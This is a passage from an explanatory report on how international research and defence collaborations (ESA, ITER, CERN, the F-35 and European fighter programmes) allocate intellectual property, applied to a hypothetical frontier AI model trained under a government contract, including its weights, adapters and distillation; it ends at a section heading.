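A government can sometimes compel a firm within its own borders to hand over technology, but it cannot compel a partner country to do so. States that fund development together therefore have to agree beforehand who will own the results and what each member may do with them. Most of these agreements give ownership to whoever did the work and license the members to use the results for the project's purpose. The agreements differ more over background technology, which is developed outside the project and has also caused bitter disputes in joint weapons programmes.

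The table compares six sets of rules. The European Space Agency (ESA) places development contracts with firms in its member states. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. INTELSAT ran a worldwide satellite network for its member countries until it was privatised in 2001. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Horizon Europe is the EU's main civilian research programme, and the European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development.

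| Body | Title to foreground | What members get | Background | Use outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA, fully funded contracts | The contractor | Free use for ESA's programmes, favourable terms for a state's own public needs | Free, but only for the project in the contract | At market price, if the contractor agrees |
| ITER | Whoever generates it | Free use for public fusion research | Free for the same research if the reactor needs it, except trade secrets and know-how | Commercial fusion on equal terms, other fields by negotiation |
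| INTELSAT, 1971 | The contractor | Free use in the satellite system | Fair terms, and only where needed to use the foreground | On fair and reasonable terms |
| CERN, purchases | CERN | No automatic licence, but preference for members' industry in technology transfer | Free within CERN's activities | Free commercial licence for the contractor on request |
| Horizon Europe | The participant that generates it | Free non-commercial use by EU bodies for EU policy | Shared among participants, not with EU bodies | The owner may exploit it |
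| European Defence Fund | The participant that generates it | Limited access for governments, mainly to research results | Shared among participants as the work requires | The owner may exploit it, with limits on transfers abroad |

### Who gets title

CERN is the only one of the six that normally takes title from its suppliers. Under the general conditions of CERN (2023), whatever a contractor generates under the contract belongs exclusively to CERN, and the contractor must deliver it in a format that CERN can modify. The contractor can ask for a free, non-exclusive licence to exploit the work commercially, on condition that it reports on its use every year for five years. With this licence, a firm that designs a new power supply for CERN can still sell the design, but it cannot stop CERN from giving it to a competitor.

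CERN claims less intellectual property when it isn't the sole customer for new work. A vendor of standard software keeps its intellectual property, including improvements made during the contract, unless CERN requested or paid for them. When CERN and a company do research together, each normally owns what it generates, according to CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020).

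ESA leaves title with the contractor but expects it to use the technology. ESA's *Fully Funded Contracts (Part II A)* explains that a contractor must tell the agency whether it will seek a patent or other registered right. If the contractor won't seek one, ESA can make it assign the right to register to an interested third party on favourable terms, or to the agency for nothing. If the contractor registers a right but doesn't exploit it, ESA can make it license the right to an interested third party on favourable terms or, if there is no such party, assign the right to the agency for nothing. The contractor reports on its progress after three and ten years. During those ten years, it may owe ESA a fee if it exploits the technology outside the participating states or for non-space purposes.

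These duties resemble the Bayh-Dole rules in the United States, but ESA's power over an idle owner is stronger than march-in because ESA can obtain title. ESA has less power when the contractor shares the cost. Under ESA's *Partly Funded Contracts (Part II B)*, it cannot demand the rights merely because the contractor chose not to register them.

Ownership at ITER is more complicated because members contribute much of the reactor as finished components, which each member buys from its own industry through a domestic agency. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) leaves national law to determine, under its annex on intellectual property, whether the member, its agency or its contractor takes title. Firms that make similar parts in different countries may therefore have different rights. One option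 in the model contract of Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for ITER, makes the agency and the contractor joint owners.

The ITER Organization, the international body that runs the reactor, owns what its staff generate. This includes staff on loan from members, so a laboratory that lends ITER an engineer does not own what the engineer invents there. If two members create something together and nobody can separate their contributions, they own it jointly and have to negotiate how each may use it.

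Horizon Europe has a similar rule for joint results, and the EU does not take title to the results it funds. Participants still have to reconcile their own policies on ownership and publication. The European Science Foundation's *Guidelines for Addressing Intellectual Property Challenges* (2025) reports that the same intellectual property problems recur across many EU-funded projects, partly because the programme asks participants to share their science openly and also to protect results they could exploit.

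### What members may do with the results

The licences that members receive depend on what they will use the technology for. Suppose a company writes a program for analysing satellite images under a fully funded ESA contract. ESA can use the program on its next satellite for free, and so can a member state or another firm working on that satellite. A member state's flood agency that wants the program for its own work gets favourable terms but still has to pay. A university can use it for research at no cost, unless this would harm the company's legitimate commercial interests. A rival that wants to sell it to farmers must pay the market price, and the company can refuse if the sale would hurt its business.

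Those rights would be of little use if only one firm could make the product. ESA can therefore order further supplies from another company if the original contractor asks an unreasonable price or cannot deliver in time. According to ESA's summary of its other contract terms, the original contractor may have to help its replacement for reasonable pay. That help could include some of the know-how that isn't in the drawings.

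Under Article 17 of INTELSAT's operating agreement, the organisation was to acquire the rights that it and its members needed in common, "but no more than those rights". Contractors kept title but had to disclose their inventions and technical information to INTELSAT without charge. Members, and firms in their countries, could use the results for free in the satellite network and its ground stations. For any other use, they had to agree fair and reasonable terms with the owner.

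A private firm can manage shared technology without owning it, as one did for INTELSAT. The treaty, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), had a management contractor run INTELSAT's licensing system. The contractor advised the board on acquiring and protecting rights and signed licences for the organisation. The first contractor was the Communications Satellite Corporation, an American company. It represented INTELSAT in negotiations over these rights and licences but had to follow the board's decisions and the treaty's rules on inventions.

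The ITER agreement sets different licensing terms for public research and commercial use. Members get a free, irrevocable licence to one another's results for publicly sponsored fusion research. A member whose companies want to build commercial fusion plants also gets a licence, but its companies may have to pay. The owner must offer them terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else, and it cannot refuse a licence once it has offered such terms to outsiders. For uses unrelated to fusion, such as a medical scanner that uses ITER's magnet technology, the agreement only encourages owners to license their technology.

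Horizon Europe's rules mainly protect the companies and universities in a project from one another. Each can use the others' results for free to do its share of the work, and on fair and reasonable terms to exploit its own results. EU institutions can use the results for free for their own policies, but not commercially. The European Defence Fund gives the EU no ownership of the products of development projects and no intellectual property claim over them. Governments that jointly hire a participant to develop research results further can use those results for that contract without paying royalties.

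Among these arrangements, ESA's is the closest to the government-purpose rights in American defence contracts. But the American licence covers any activity in which the government is a party, while ESA distinguishes between its own programmes and the wider needs of its member states. A member state may therefore have to pay for some public uses even though it has contributed to ESA.

### How much of a firm's earlier technology they reach

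In all six, the owner keeps title to background technology. Members usually have a narrower right to use it than to use the foreground.

An ESA contractor must tell the agency about any background intellectual property it intends to use. Under a fully funded contract, ESA gets a free, irrevocable licence to that background, but only for the project named in the contract. A firm on another ESA project that needs the same background to use or modify a product of the first contract must pay market rates, and the owner can refuse a licence that would harm its legitimate commercial interests. Under a partly funded contract, ESA may also have to pay, but on favourable terms, according to ESA's *What is Background Intellectual Property?*.

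CERN's licence is broader in one respect, because it comes automatically with whatever CERN buys and lets CERN or a firm of its choice repair, modify and replace the item. A supplier therefore can't use an old patent to keep CERN tied to it for maintenance. But the licence covers only CERN's own activities, so a member state that wants to use the same equipment in a hospital can't rely on it.

INTELSAT could obtain rights to a contractor's background technology only on fair and reasonable terms, only to the extent it needed them to use the foreground technology, and only if the contractor had the right to license it. In exceptional cases, the board could relax even this limited requirement on contractors. This let INTELSAT hire a firm whose best technology came with restrictions, but it left INTELSAT with weaker rights.

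ITER Organization's *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* notes that duties to give access can differ greatly from one category of intellectual property to another. If a component contains patented background intellectual property that ITER needs, the other members can use the patent for free in public fusion research. If it contains trade secrets or know-how, the ITER Organization gets a free licence to use them to build, run and repair the reactor, but must keep them confidential. The other members get only the owner's promise to do its best to license the secrets commercially or sell them the finished part.

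If a Japanese company supplies ITER with a superconducting cable made by a secret process, ITER can use the company's instructions to repair the cable, but a Korean laboratory that wants its own may have to buy one. This lets the company take part without teaching competitors how to make its product, but it leaves the members more dependent on the company.

The annex also protects know-how only if someone has documented it, so the definition excludes what an experienced engineer knows but has never recorded. ITER partly makes up for this with staff on loan and visiting researchers, who can learn by working on the machine.

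Participants in Horizon Europe identify the earlier technology they bring to a project, called "background", before the project starts, and can agree to limit access to it. The European Defence Fund also expects participants to share the background that the work requires. Neither programme gives the funder a general right to take a company's background and pass it to someone outside the project.

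### Why fighter programmes quarrel over background technology

A fusion reactor can work for decades without every member of the project knowing how to make every part. An air force has a stronger reason to want that knowledge, because it needs to change its aircraft as threats change, and in a war it may not want to wait for another country's permission or engineers. But the companies in a joint programme have reason to withhold it, because they also sell competing aircraft and have often developed their most valuable methods over several generations of earlier designs.

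Partners can also keep what they learn from each other's background intellectual property after the partnership ends. Once a competitor's engineers have studied a flight-control system, a contract may forbid them to copy the code, but they will still know how the system works. The owner therefore wants to share as little as possible until it is sure the partners will finish the aircraft together, while its partners want access before they have spent too much to leave.

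#### The F-35's source code

Eight partner countries, including Britain, Italy and the Netherlands, originally helped to pay for the F-35. Britain contributed about $2 billion to its development and wanted enough access to the software to maintain and upgrade its jets independently. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, warned US senators that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the technology it needed. That May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the jet with "operational sovereignty".

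This promise did not include the source code. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would get it. The United States would instead make changes centrally and distribute them. The United States argues that sharing the code would expose the jet's most sensitive technology and let countries create incompatible versions. The partners reply that they helped pay for a jet they cannot freely adapt.

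The compromise was to let partners prepare their own mission data, the files that help the F-35 recognise radars and other threats. Britain and Australia prepare theirs at a shared laboratory in Florida. This gives them some control over how the jet performs, but they cannot add a new missile on their own. In July 2025 Britain's National Audit Office reported that the Meteor and Spear 3 missiles would not be ready on British F-35s until the early 2030s. Lack of access to the source code is only one cause of the delay, but it means the American programme has to do work that Britain might otherwise have done itself.

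Doubts about this dependence grew in 2025, when rumours spread that the United States could disable foreign F-35s remotely. The programme office said in March that the jet had no "kill switch", but an aircraft still becomes less useful without updates, spare parts or new mission data. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that owners could "jailbreak" the software as people do with an iPhone. He did not explain how. The partners paid for the jet but still do not have the code, just as F-35 mechanics lack technical data they need.

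#### Dassault and Airbus

France, Germany and Spain agreed to develop a fighter as part of the Future Combat Air System. The French company Dassault was to lead the design, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain. In early 2021 the companies clashed over who could use the technology that each brought to the project, especially Dassault's flight controls.

Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, told the French Senate in March 2021 that background intellectual property belongs to the company that created it. He asked how Dassault would be protected from its competitors if it handed over its technology and the partners cancelled the project two years later. His fear was reasonable, because in the 1980s France had left the talks that led to the Eurofighter, and Dassault had built the rival Rafale instead.

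Germany and Airbus argued that a country helping to pay for the aircraft should not receive "black boxes", parts it can use but not examine or change. Without the underlying technology, German engineers would depend on Dassault for every important upgrade. Both arguments are sound, but they justify different rights. A licence could let Germany maintain and modify its own jets while barring Airbus from using Dassault's methods in another fighter. Dassault would still have to trust Airbus to keep the two kinds of work apart.

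The companies settled terms for the next phase in December 2022, and Dassault said that the agreement protected its know-how. But by February 2026 the dispute had spread well beyond technology rights. That month Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly questioned whether Germany needed the same aircraft as France, and Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said that his company would support building two separate fighters if its customers asked for them. Trappier had described the risk of such a split to the senators five years earlier.

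#### Italy's complaint about Britain

Britain, Italy and Japan are jointly developing a fighter jet in the Global Combat Air Programme. In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, accused Britain of holding back technology from its partners. He said Italy had removed its barriers to sharing and Japan had almost done so, and he called Britain's reluctance selfish and mistaken. Italy argues that equal partners cannot develop their own industries if one of them keeps the most advanced knowledge to itself.

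The British government defended the programme as a successful example of international collaboration. Britain also has plausible legal reasons for caution about sharing technology. British firms have worked on the F-35 and other American projects, and they cannot pass on US-controlled technology without American permission. They may also have promised confidentiality to partners in earlier programmes. These constraints would justify withholding particular items, but not a general refusal to share British technology.

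In June 2025 BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company launched Edgewing, a joint venture in which each owns a third. Edgewing is responsible for the design throughout the aircraft's life, so it is a natural place to hold the new technology the partners create together. But the equal shareholding does not transfer technology the parents already owned, so each parent must still license or assign what Edgewing needs.

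### Export controls and national security

Export controls can stop technology from crossing a border even when the recipient has a generous licence to use it. The ITER agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, does not require members to transfer equipment or technology contrary to their export control laws. A member could therefore have a free licence to an invention but be unable to get the technical file that explains how to use it. The agreement also limits the use of the project's technology to peaceful purposes, although members remain free to use what they develop independently.

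ESA puts much of this risk on the contractor. Under its 2015 general clauses, ESA can terminate a contract for fault if the contractor does not obtain the required export licences. The clauses excuse several other failures when the cause is outside the contractor's control, but not a missing licence, so a firm could lose the contract because its own government refused a licence. ESA's *Rules on Information, Data and Intellectual Property* (2014) adds controls on transfers outside the member states, which apply on top of national controls.

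American rules are especially far-reaching. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technical data as well as equipment, and a foreign company that receives such data generally needs US approval to pass it on. One controlled component can therefore limit what partners may do with a whole aircraft. To avoid this problem, the European Defence Fund requires the results of development projects to be free from control or restriction by outside countries. This makes the results easier for Europeans to share but can exclude the best available component.

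Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A state can invoke this exception against an ordinary duty to share information, though EU courts can review whether it has exceeded the exception's limits.

Partners can also block sales of the finished product. Germany, one of the four countries that build the Eurofighter, opposed a British sale to Saudi Arabia until January 2024. British companies had the right to make their share of the aircraft but could not fulfil the sale without German consent. Export permission therefore deserves as much attention in negotiations as ownership.

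Governments could apply similar controls to AI. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It announced that May that it would rescind the rule, but a future government could issue another. If an international project stored its only copy of a model in the United States, such a rule might leave its foreign members with a licence to the weights but no lawful way to receive them.

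### When a member leaves

ITER has the clearest rule on what happens when a member leaves. Any member except Euratom, which hosts the reactor, can give notice to withdraw after the agreement has been in force for ten years. It must still pay its share of construction, and of decommissioning if it leaves while the reactor is operating. In return, it keeps the licences it has received, and the other members keep those it has granted, including licences to patents they have come to rely on.

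The agreement has no article on expelling a member, and Russia kept its place after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. This protects a small member from a hostile majority, but it also prevents the others from using an ordinary vote to cut off a member they no longer trust.

INTELSAT treated departure mainly as a financial matter. It valued its assets and owed the departing member an amount in proportion to that member's investment share, less the member's debts. It could spread the payments over as long as it took to repay the remaining members' capital. This works for satellites, which have a recorded cost and a limited life, but members would find it harder to agree on the value of an unpublished research method.

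Horizon Europe leaves many of the details to an agreement among the participants. Under DESCA, a widely used model for these agreements, a participant that leaves with the others' consent keeps access to results developed up to that date. If the others remove a participant for breaking its obligations, it loses its access rights. This discourages participants from joining, collecting the technology that others brought to the project and then ceasing to cooperate. In both cases, the departing participant must continue to give the remaining participants access to its own technology.

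A partner may have little protection when a dispute is about security. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019, after Turkey accepted a Russian air-defence system. American officials had a serious concern that operating both systems together would expose the F-35's secrets to Russia. Turkey had contributed to the programme for years, and its companies had made hundreds of parts for the jet. This gave it no dependable right to the finished product, and it did not receive the aircraft it had ordered.

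A member that leaves with an undisputed continuing licence can keep using what it already has, but it will usually stop receiving new versions, and its staff will lose access to the people who make them.

### Who settles disputes

Of these bodies, INTELSAT gave its members the strongest legal remedy. If members could not settle a legal dispute within a reasonable time, it went to a tribunal of three. Each side chose one arbitrator, and those two chose a president from a standing panel of legal experts. The tribunal could propose temporary measures to protect each side's rights, and its decision was binding. It met in private, which would suit a dispute over secret technology, since a public trial might reveal the information in dispute.

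Disputes under ESA contracts go first to a board made up of two senior representatives from each side and the agency's industrial ombudsman. The board has two months to decide. If either side rejects its decision, the dispute can go to arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, and the arbitration ruling cannot be appealed. CERN also sends commercial disputes to arbitration, because as an intergovernmental organisation it is not subject to national courts.

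ITER's members first try to settle disputes by consulting each other. Either side can then ask the chair of ITER's council to mediate. The mediator has 30 days to call a meeting and another 60 to finish, but can only recommend a solution. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree. The F-35 partners accepted even less outside control. Their 2006 memorandum says they will resolve disputes only by consulting one another, and rules out national courts and international tribunals.

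In EU-funded projects, the EU's General Court in Luxembourg hears a participant's disputes with the European Commission over a grant, while participants choose in their own agreement how to settle disputes with each other. Disputes over whether the project has met its conditions and over who owns the result could therefore go to different judges.

Governments have an understandable reason to avoid binding decisions about military technology, because a tribunal might order them to share something they consider dangerous. Without a tribunal, however, a member of a project has to rely on its bargaining power. Britain could threaten not to buy the F-35, but a smaller customer would have had much less influence.

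### The US–Japan partnership in AI for science

The Genesis Mission has raised these issues for AI. Japan became its first international partner on 4 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams from twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese research institutions will have access to supercomputers in both countries. Their projects include laboratories that use AI and robots to run experiments.

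The partners do not appear to have published terms on who will own the resulting models, data and inventions. The announcement covers money, institutions and research topics. It builds on a technology agreement signed in 2025 and a statement of intent from January 2026, but statements of intent are not normally detailed enough to assign ownership of a particular model's weights.

Without a special agreement, the participating institutions will probably own most of what they create, because the United States and Japan both usually let contractors keep title to publicly funded inventions. Japan adopted its version of the Bayh-Dole rule in 1999. Because the US government cannot transfer its licence, the two sides would have to write any Japanese rights into the funding agreements.

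A jointly trained model will be harder to divide than an invention, because nobody can separate the influence of an American laboratory's starting weights from that of a Japanese institute's data in the finished model. Under ITER's rules, partners jointly own what they develop together and negotiate the details.

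## Who would own a frontier model built under contract?

Like partners who train a model together, a government and its contractor have to work out what each contributed. The answer depends heavily on their agreement, as a hypothetical case shows. A frontier lab has spent $1.2 billion of its own money on a base model, a general-purpose model that engineers can train further for particular tasks. On 1 January 2027 it signs an agreement with a public project, which pays $600 million for further training on scientific and defence problems. The lab also spends $200 million from its indirect cost pools on safety tools, such as monitoring systems, that its staff use in the work. The project therefore pays directly for 30% of the $2 billion total.

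The table shows what the government or treaty body could do with each asset. The lab keeps title unless an entry gives it to someone else. An asterisk marks an inference, and the other entries follow from the text of the rules or sample agreements. The treaty column applies ESA's and ITER's rules by analogy, so all of it is inference. The defence column assumes that weights count as non-commercial software. The government-title column assumes terms like those in GSA's March 2026 draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*.

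| Asset | Commercial licence | Defence contract | Genesis, open | Genesis, proprietary | Government title | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Vendor's terms | Restricted rights, if delivered | Unlimited rights, if delivered | Limited rights, if delivered* | Use during the contract | Use for the project or facility |
| Further-trained weights, in one file | Vendor's terms* | Government-purpose rights, then unlimited from 2032* | Unlimited rights, if delivered; parties choose the owner | Confidential for a set period, then unlimited; parties choose the owner | Government owns* | Free use for the body's purposes |
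| Training code written for the project | None* | Unlimited rights, if separable | Unlimited rights, if delivered | Confidential, then unlimited | Government owns | Free use for the body's purposes |
| Project data | Agency keeps what it supplied* | Unlimited rights in technical data; the rest unclear* | Unlimited rights, if delivered | Confidential, then unlimited | Government owns | Free use for the body's purposes |
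| Safety tools | None* | Restricted rights, if delivered | Unlimited rights, if delivered | Unclear* | Use during the contract* | Use for the project or facility |
| Inventions | Licence and march-in, if the contract pays for development* | Licence and march-in | Licence and march-in | Licence and march-in | Licence and march-in, unless the agency invokes an exception | Free use for the body's purposes |
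| Know-how | None | Only what the lab records and delivers | Only what the lab records and delivers | Only what the lab records and delivers | Recorded secrets, if the contract assigns them* | Documented know-how, for the facility only |

### Results that may look wrong

The commercial licence is the worst outcome for the government. Under the DFARS software clause, a product can still be commercial if it needs only "minor modification", and a change can be minor, whatever it costs, if it does not significantly alter the software's non-governmental function. The lab could argue that a general-purpose chatbot is the same product after $600 million of training in physics. If that argument succeeded, the government would get only the lab's usual licence. To defeat it, the agency would have to show that the training significantly changed what ordinary customers can do with the model. Calling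 the model commercial would not remove the government's patent rights, because these depend on whether the contract pays for research or development.

The government would have only restricted rights in the safety tools even if it reimbursed part of their cost as overhead, because the defence rules treat development paid for through indirect cost pools as privately funded.

The agency could also have unlimited rights in new training code that it has never seen, because DoD does not necessarily need delivery to obtain rights in software, as Evans and Conroy point out. The lab therefore needs to trace who paid for each change to its code. The agency still needs a delivery or ordering term to get a copy.

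The open Genesis terms are the riskiest for the lab. They give the government unlimited rights in all delivered data, and the Department of Energy counts code and weights as data. The open appendix has no exception for work a company funded itself. If the lab handed over its base weights so the new model could run, the department could publish $1.2 billion of private work. The lab could try to keep the base model on its own servers, but the sample milestone requires it to provide the finished model to scientists through the department's American Science Cloud. The sample agreement for open work with a national laboratory also forbids the parties to exchange proprietary information. A lab with a secret base model would presumably insist on the proprietary version.

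That version lets a company put a limited-rights label on privately developed data other than software. It defines "restricted computer software" but provides no label for it, and the government gets unlimited rights in delivered data that lacks a proper label. The lab would therefore want its base weights to count as data rather than software here, although under a defence contract it would usually want the opposite. Its older training code is plainly software, so it should negotiate a label before delivering any of that code.

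Neither Genesis column lists an owner for the further-trained weights because the department's sample data use agreement lets the parties choose. The party that develops the weights can own them, subject to the base model's licence, or the parties can own them jointly. Alternatively, the national laboratory can own the architecture and training code while the company owns the task-specific weights. A company that agreed to this split without reading it closely might give up ownership of code it had written years earlier.

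Under a government-title contract, the government could own the new weights while the lab owned the patent on a method used to produce them. Bayh-Dole lets the lab elect title to its inventions unless the agency invokes one of the exceptions or uses an other transaction agreement. The lab and the government could also disagree about the safety tools. The lab would call them background data because it paid for them from its own cost pools, but the government could point out that engineers built them for the contract.

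Under a treaty, an ESA-type body could use the base model for free in the project, but might have to pay if the lab's $200 million meant the contract counted as only partly funded. ITER-type rules would be harder to apply, because members could use the new weights for free in public research, but only the central organisation could use the lab's secret base model. The retrained model is a single file containing both, so members could not use the new weights without also benefiting from the secret base model.

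### Can anyone separate the new training from the base?

National Law Review describes the ownership of fine-tuned weights as a key open question in defence contracting. Companies that sell to GSA face it too. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, welcomed GSA's clarification in June that companies keep the intellectual property in their training data and model weights. If the clarification refers only to base weights, the government could still own custom models, but it would remain unclear who owns a file that combines base and custom weights.

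If the lab continues training the whole model, nearly every weight changes, so the finished weights can't be separated into those the project paid for and those it didn't. Because both private and public money went into the model, the most natural reading of the defence rules is that it has mixed funding. The government would get government-purpose rights in all of it, then unlimited rights on 1 January 2032. From that date it could publish the entire model, having paid a third of the $1.8 billion spent on training.

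The size of the government's share would not change this result. According to the Federal Register (1995), DoD rejected a proposed threshold for government participation because it saw no fair way to estimate that participation before awarding a contract, and the accounting would have been burdensome.

The lab might try to avoid mixed funding by subtracting the base weights from the new ones and claiming that the government paid only for the difference. The difference is easy to calculate if the lab saved the base model before the contract began. *227.7203-4 License rights* allows contractors to claim restricted rights in a "segregable portion" of software. But the difference does nothing on its own and would contain as many numbers as the model, and the government would say that it had ordered a working model.

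The government might make the more ambitious argument that the new weights are a separate program, paid for entirely with public money, because the lab had finished developing the base before the contract. The government would then have unlimited rights immediately. This argument ignores how much of the new model's ability came from the base, and it would give software firms good reason to refuse any public contract to revise an existing program. Mixed funding seems a more likely result than either of these, but no court has decided the point.

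### How an adapter would change the answer

The lab could avoid much of this dispute by leaving the base weights unchanged and training a small adapter, for example with a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores most of its weights in large grids called matrices. For one matrix, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives this formula:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the frozen base matrix, and W is the matrix the finished model uses. B and A are the two small matrices that make up the adapter. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A. Engineers choose α to control how strongly the adapter affects the result.

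Suppose W₀ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W₀. Multiplying B by A still produces an adjustment for every number in W₀, so a small file can change the whole matrix. *LoRA* (2021) calculates the size of a complete adapter by multiplying this count by the number of adapted matrices. For 500 such matrices, the adapter would have about 131 million numbers, compared with 33.6 billion in the matrices themselves.

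An adapter is a separate file with its own date and cost records, so it resembles a subroutine, DoD's example of a segregable part, much more closely than a subtraction does. If the project paid for all of the adapter, the funding test would probably produce these results:

| | One retrained file | Frozen base and separate adapter |
|---|---|---|
| New training, until the end of 2031 | Government-purpose rights | Unlimited rights |
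| Base model, until the end of 2031 | Government-purpose rights, as part of the same file | Restricted rights |
| From 2032 | Unlimited rights in everything | No change |

The government would get broader rights in the new work but a much less useful model. In the formula, the adapter only adjusts W₀, and adding the same numbers to a different model would usually produce nonsense. The government could publish the adapter for anyone to download and still have permission to run the base model on only one computer at a time.

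Under the Genesis terms, the government could lose the right to use the base model altogether. In the Department of Energy's sample data use agreement, each party grants a revocable licence to its background artifacts, only for work on the project. Using them afterwards requires a separate agreement. The company must also certify, to the best of its knowledge, that it has enough rights in any pre-trained model to allow its deployment on the American Science Cloud. The department could treat that certificate as permission to keep running the base model, but a separate licence would be much safer.

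Even the adapter might not be entirely publicly funded. If the lab charged some of the adapter's training costs to an indirect pool, the adapter would have mixed funding. The lab might also claim mixed funding because its engineers tested the adapter with the $200 million safety tools. That argument is weaker, since the tools are separate software that the lab can use on other models.

Engineers can also undo the separation by merging the adapter into the frozen weights, which leaves one ordinary file (*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, 2025). *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) explains that the combined matrix may be full rank, so it may lack the adapter's simple structure. Someone with only the merged file could not reliably tell which part came from the base. The same training could therefore lead to different legal claims depending on which files the lab delivered.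 An agency and a lab that agree to use an adapter should specify whether anyone may merge it.

This choice affects the quality of the model as well as the rights in it. *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA can be less accurate than full fine-tuning and often learns more slowly, although the paper's own adapter method substantially narrows the gap. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) says full fine-tuning costs more because it updates billions of parameters. A lab with $600 million to spend would probably prefer to retrain the whole model. If it proposed an adapter instead, the agency would need to ask whether the reason was technical or legal.

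### Training from scratch

If the project pays to train a new model from scratch, there is no privately funded base model to separate it from. If weights are software, the government would have unlimited rights in them under a defence contract's funding test as soon as the lab had developed them. The lab would still hold title and could sell the model to other customers.

The government could lose that advantage through a small accounting decision. If training costs $1.8 billion and the lab charges $5 million of its engineers' time to a research pool, the model would have mixed funding, and the government would have to wait until 2032 for unlimited rights. An agency can prevent this by requiring the lab to charge every cost of the training run directly to the contract.

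A new model would also make a government-title contract much simpler, because the government would own a file with no private weights in it. But the lab would still own the older training code used to produce the model, so the government could run and change the model without being able to train another.

### Distilling the project's model

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's answers. Suppose the lab has the project's model write ten million worked solutions to chemistry problems, then trains a cheaper commercial model on them. The commercial model contains none of the project's weights. Under a defence contract, the lab holds title to the project's model and may use it commercially, so the government would probably have no rights in the distilled model. This is an inference, because the defence clause does not mention distillation. If the lab produced the solutions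 at public expense during the contract, the government might have rights in them as technical data, but not in a model the lab later trained on them.

The Genesis terms go further because they define AI artifacts to include outputs and synthetic data. The parties must coordinate before they commercialise artifacts developed in the project. This requirement clearly covers selling the chemistry solutions if the lab produced them as part of the project. It is less clear whether the requirement covers selling a model trained on them.

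A contract that gives the government title to the model could prevent the contractor from distilling it at all. Under GSA's March draft, a contractor could not "derive benefit from" custom developments without written permission, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Using the government's model to improve a commercial product is clearly a benefit.

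Distillation could also help the government. If it had government-purpose rights and a copy of the weights, it could have a rival lab distil the project's model into a new one for public use. The rival could not use the project's weights for its private customers until the five years ended. With only restricted rights, the government could not give the rival the weights for this purpose. Both conclusions are inferences from the general rules on use and disclosure.

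### Reusing what the lab learned

Engineers on the project might discover that giving a model its training problems in a particular order stops long runs from failing. If this is a patentable invention, the defence and Genesis texts clearly allow the lab to keep title and use it commercially, while the government gets a free licence. The Genesis patent terms expressly extend that licence to the American Science Cloud and to developing AI models for science and engineering.

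Those terms also require the lab to manufacture substantially in the United States any products that use its subject inventions, unless the Department of Energy agrees otherwise. If the lab breaks this promise, the department can demand title to every invention made under the agreement, without compensation, which is an unusually severe penalty. The wording suits physical products such as batteries better than AI models. A lab that used the invention to train its next model in a foreign data centre would need to know beforehand whether the department counted that as manufacturing.

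Most of what engineers learn will never be patented. The defence and Genesis terms do not stop them from applying general lessons they remember to the lab's next model. A ban on benefiting from custom developments might, but an agency would struggle to prove that an engineer's idea came from its project rather than the lab's other work.

The Genesis data use agreement makes the parties record some of this knowledge. They must keep training logs, settings and the random seeds that start a run, in enough detail to reproduce the results. A government engineer could learn a lot from these records. But the agreement only requires the parties to keep them, so the department would need to list them as deliverables to be sure of getting its own copy.

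### A successor model

If the contract ends in 2029, the lab might use its own money to train a successor from the project's weights. The older DFARS clause protected the government's rights in the "unchanged portions" of reused software. Even under that clause, the government would find it difficult to claim rights in the successor, because further training changes nearly all the weights.

The government could argue that the successor has mixed funding, since $600 million of public money helped to produce its starting point. That would be consistent with counting the lab's earlier $1.2 billion when deciding the rights in the project's model. But a court would probably reject the claim because the lab did not develop the successor under the contract. Even if the government won, the contract would not require the lab to deliver the new weights. The government's patent licence is more secure.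 If the successor uses a subject invention, the government can use that invention in its own model.

An adapter would give the government a slightly better claim, because the government would keep its rights in the adapter file if the lab reused that file in a later product. However, an adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained for, so a lab with a new base model would normally train a new adapter.

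Under the Genesis terms, each side's rights depend on who receives the main licence to deploy the project's models. If the company receives it, the company can distribute the models in the United States, and the department agrees not to share non-public artifacts outside the government for two years, except with support contractors and laboratory operators. If the department and the national laboratory's operator receive it, the company can share the artifacts only with its own support contractors, under a confidentiality agreement. An AI company that accepted those terms and built its next commercial model from the project's weights might be unable to release that model.

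The lab could avoid that problem by going back to its original base model. It would have to do the same under a government-title contract, because the government would own the later weights. Its engineers would already know which methods had worked, so repeating the training would probably cost much less than $600 million.

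## Which division of rights serves a public project best?

In the $600 million example, the same lab and government had very different rights under different contracts. A public project that settles its terms before training starts can choose among those outcomes. The contractor could own the model and license it to the public, the government could own it, an international body could own it for its members, or the project could release it for anyone to use. The choice affects which labs will take part, how secure the weights are, who gains power and money, and whether the work can continue if the lab leaves.

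### If the contractor owns it

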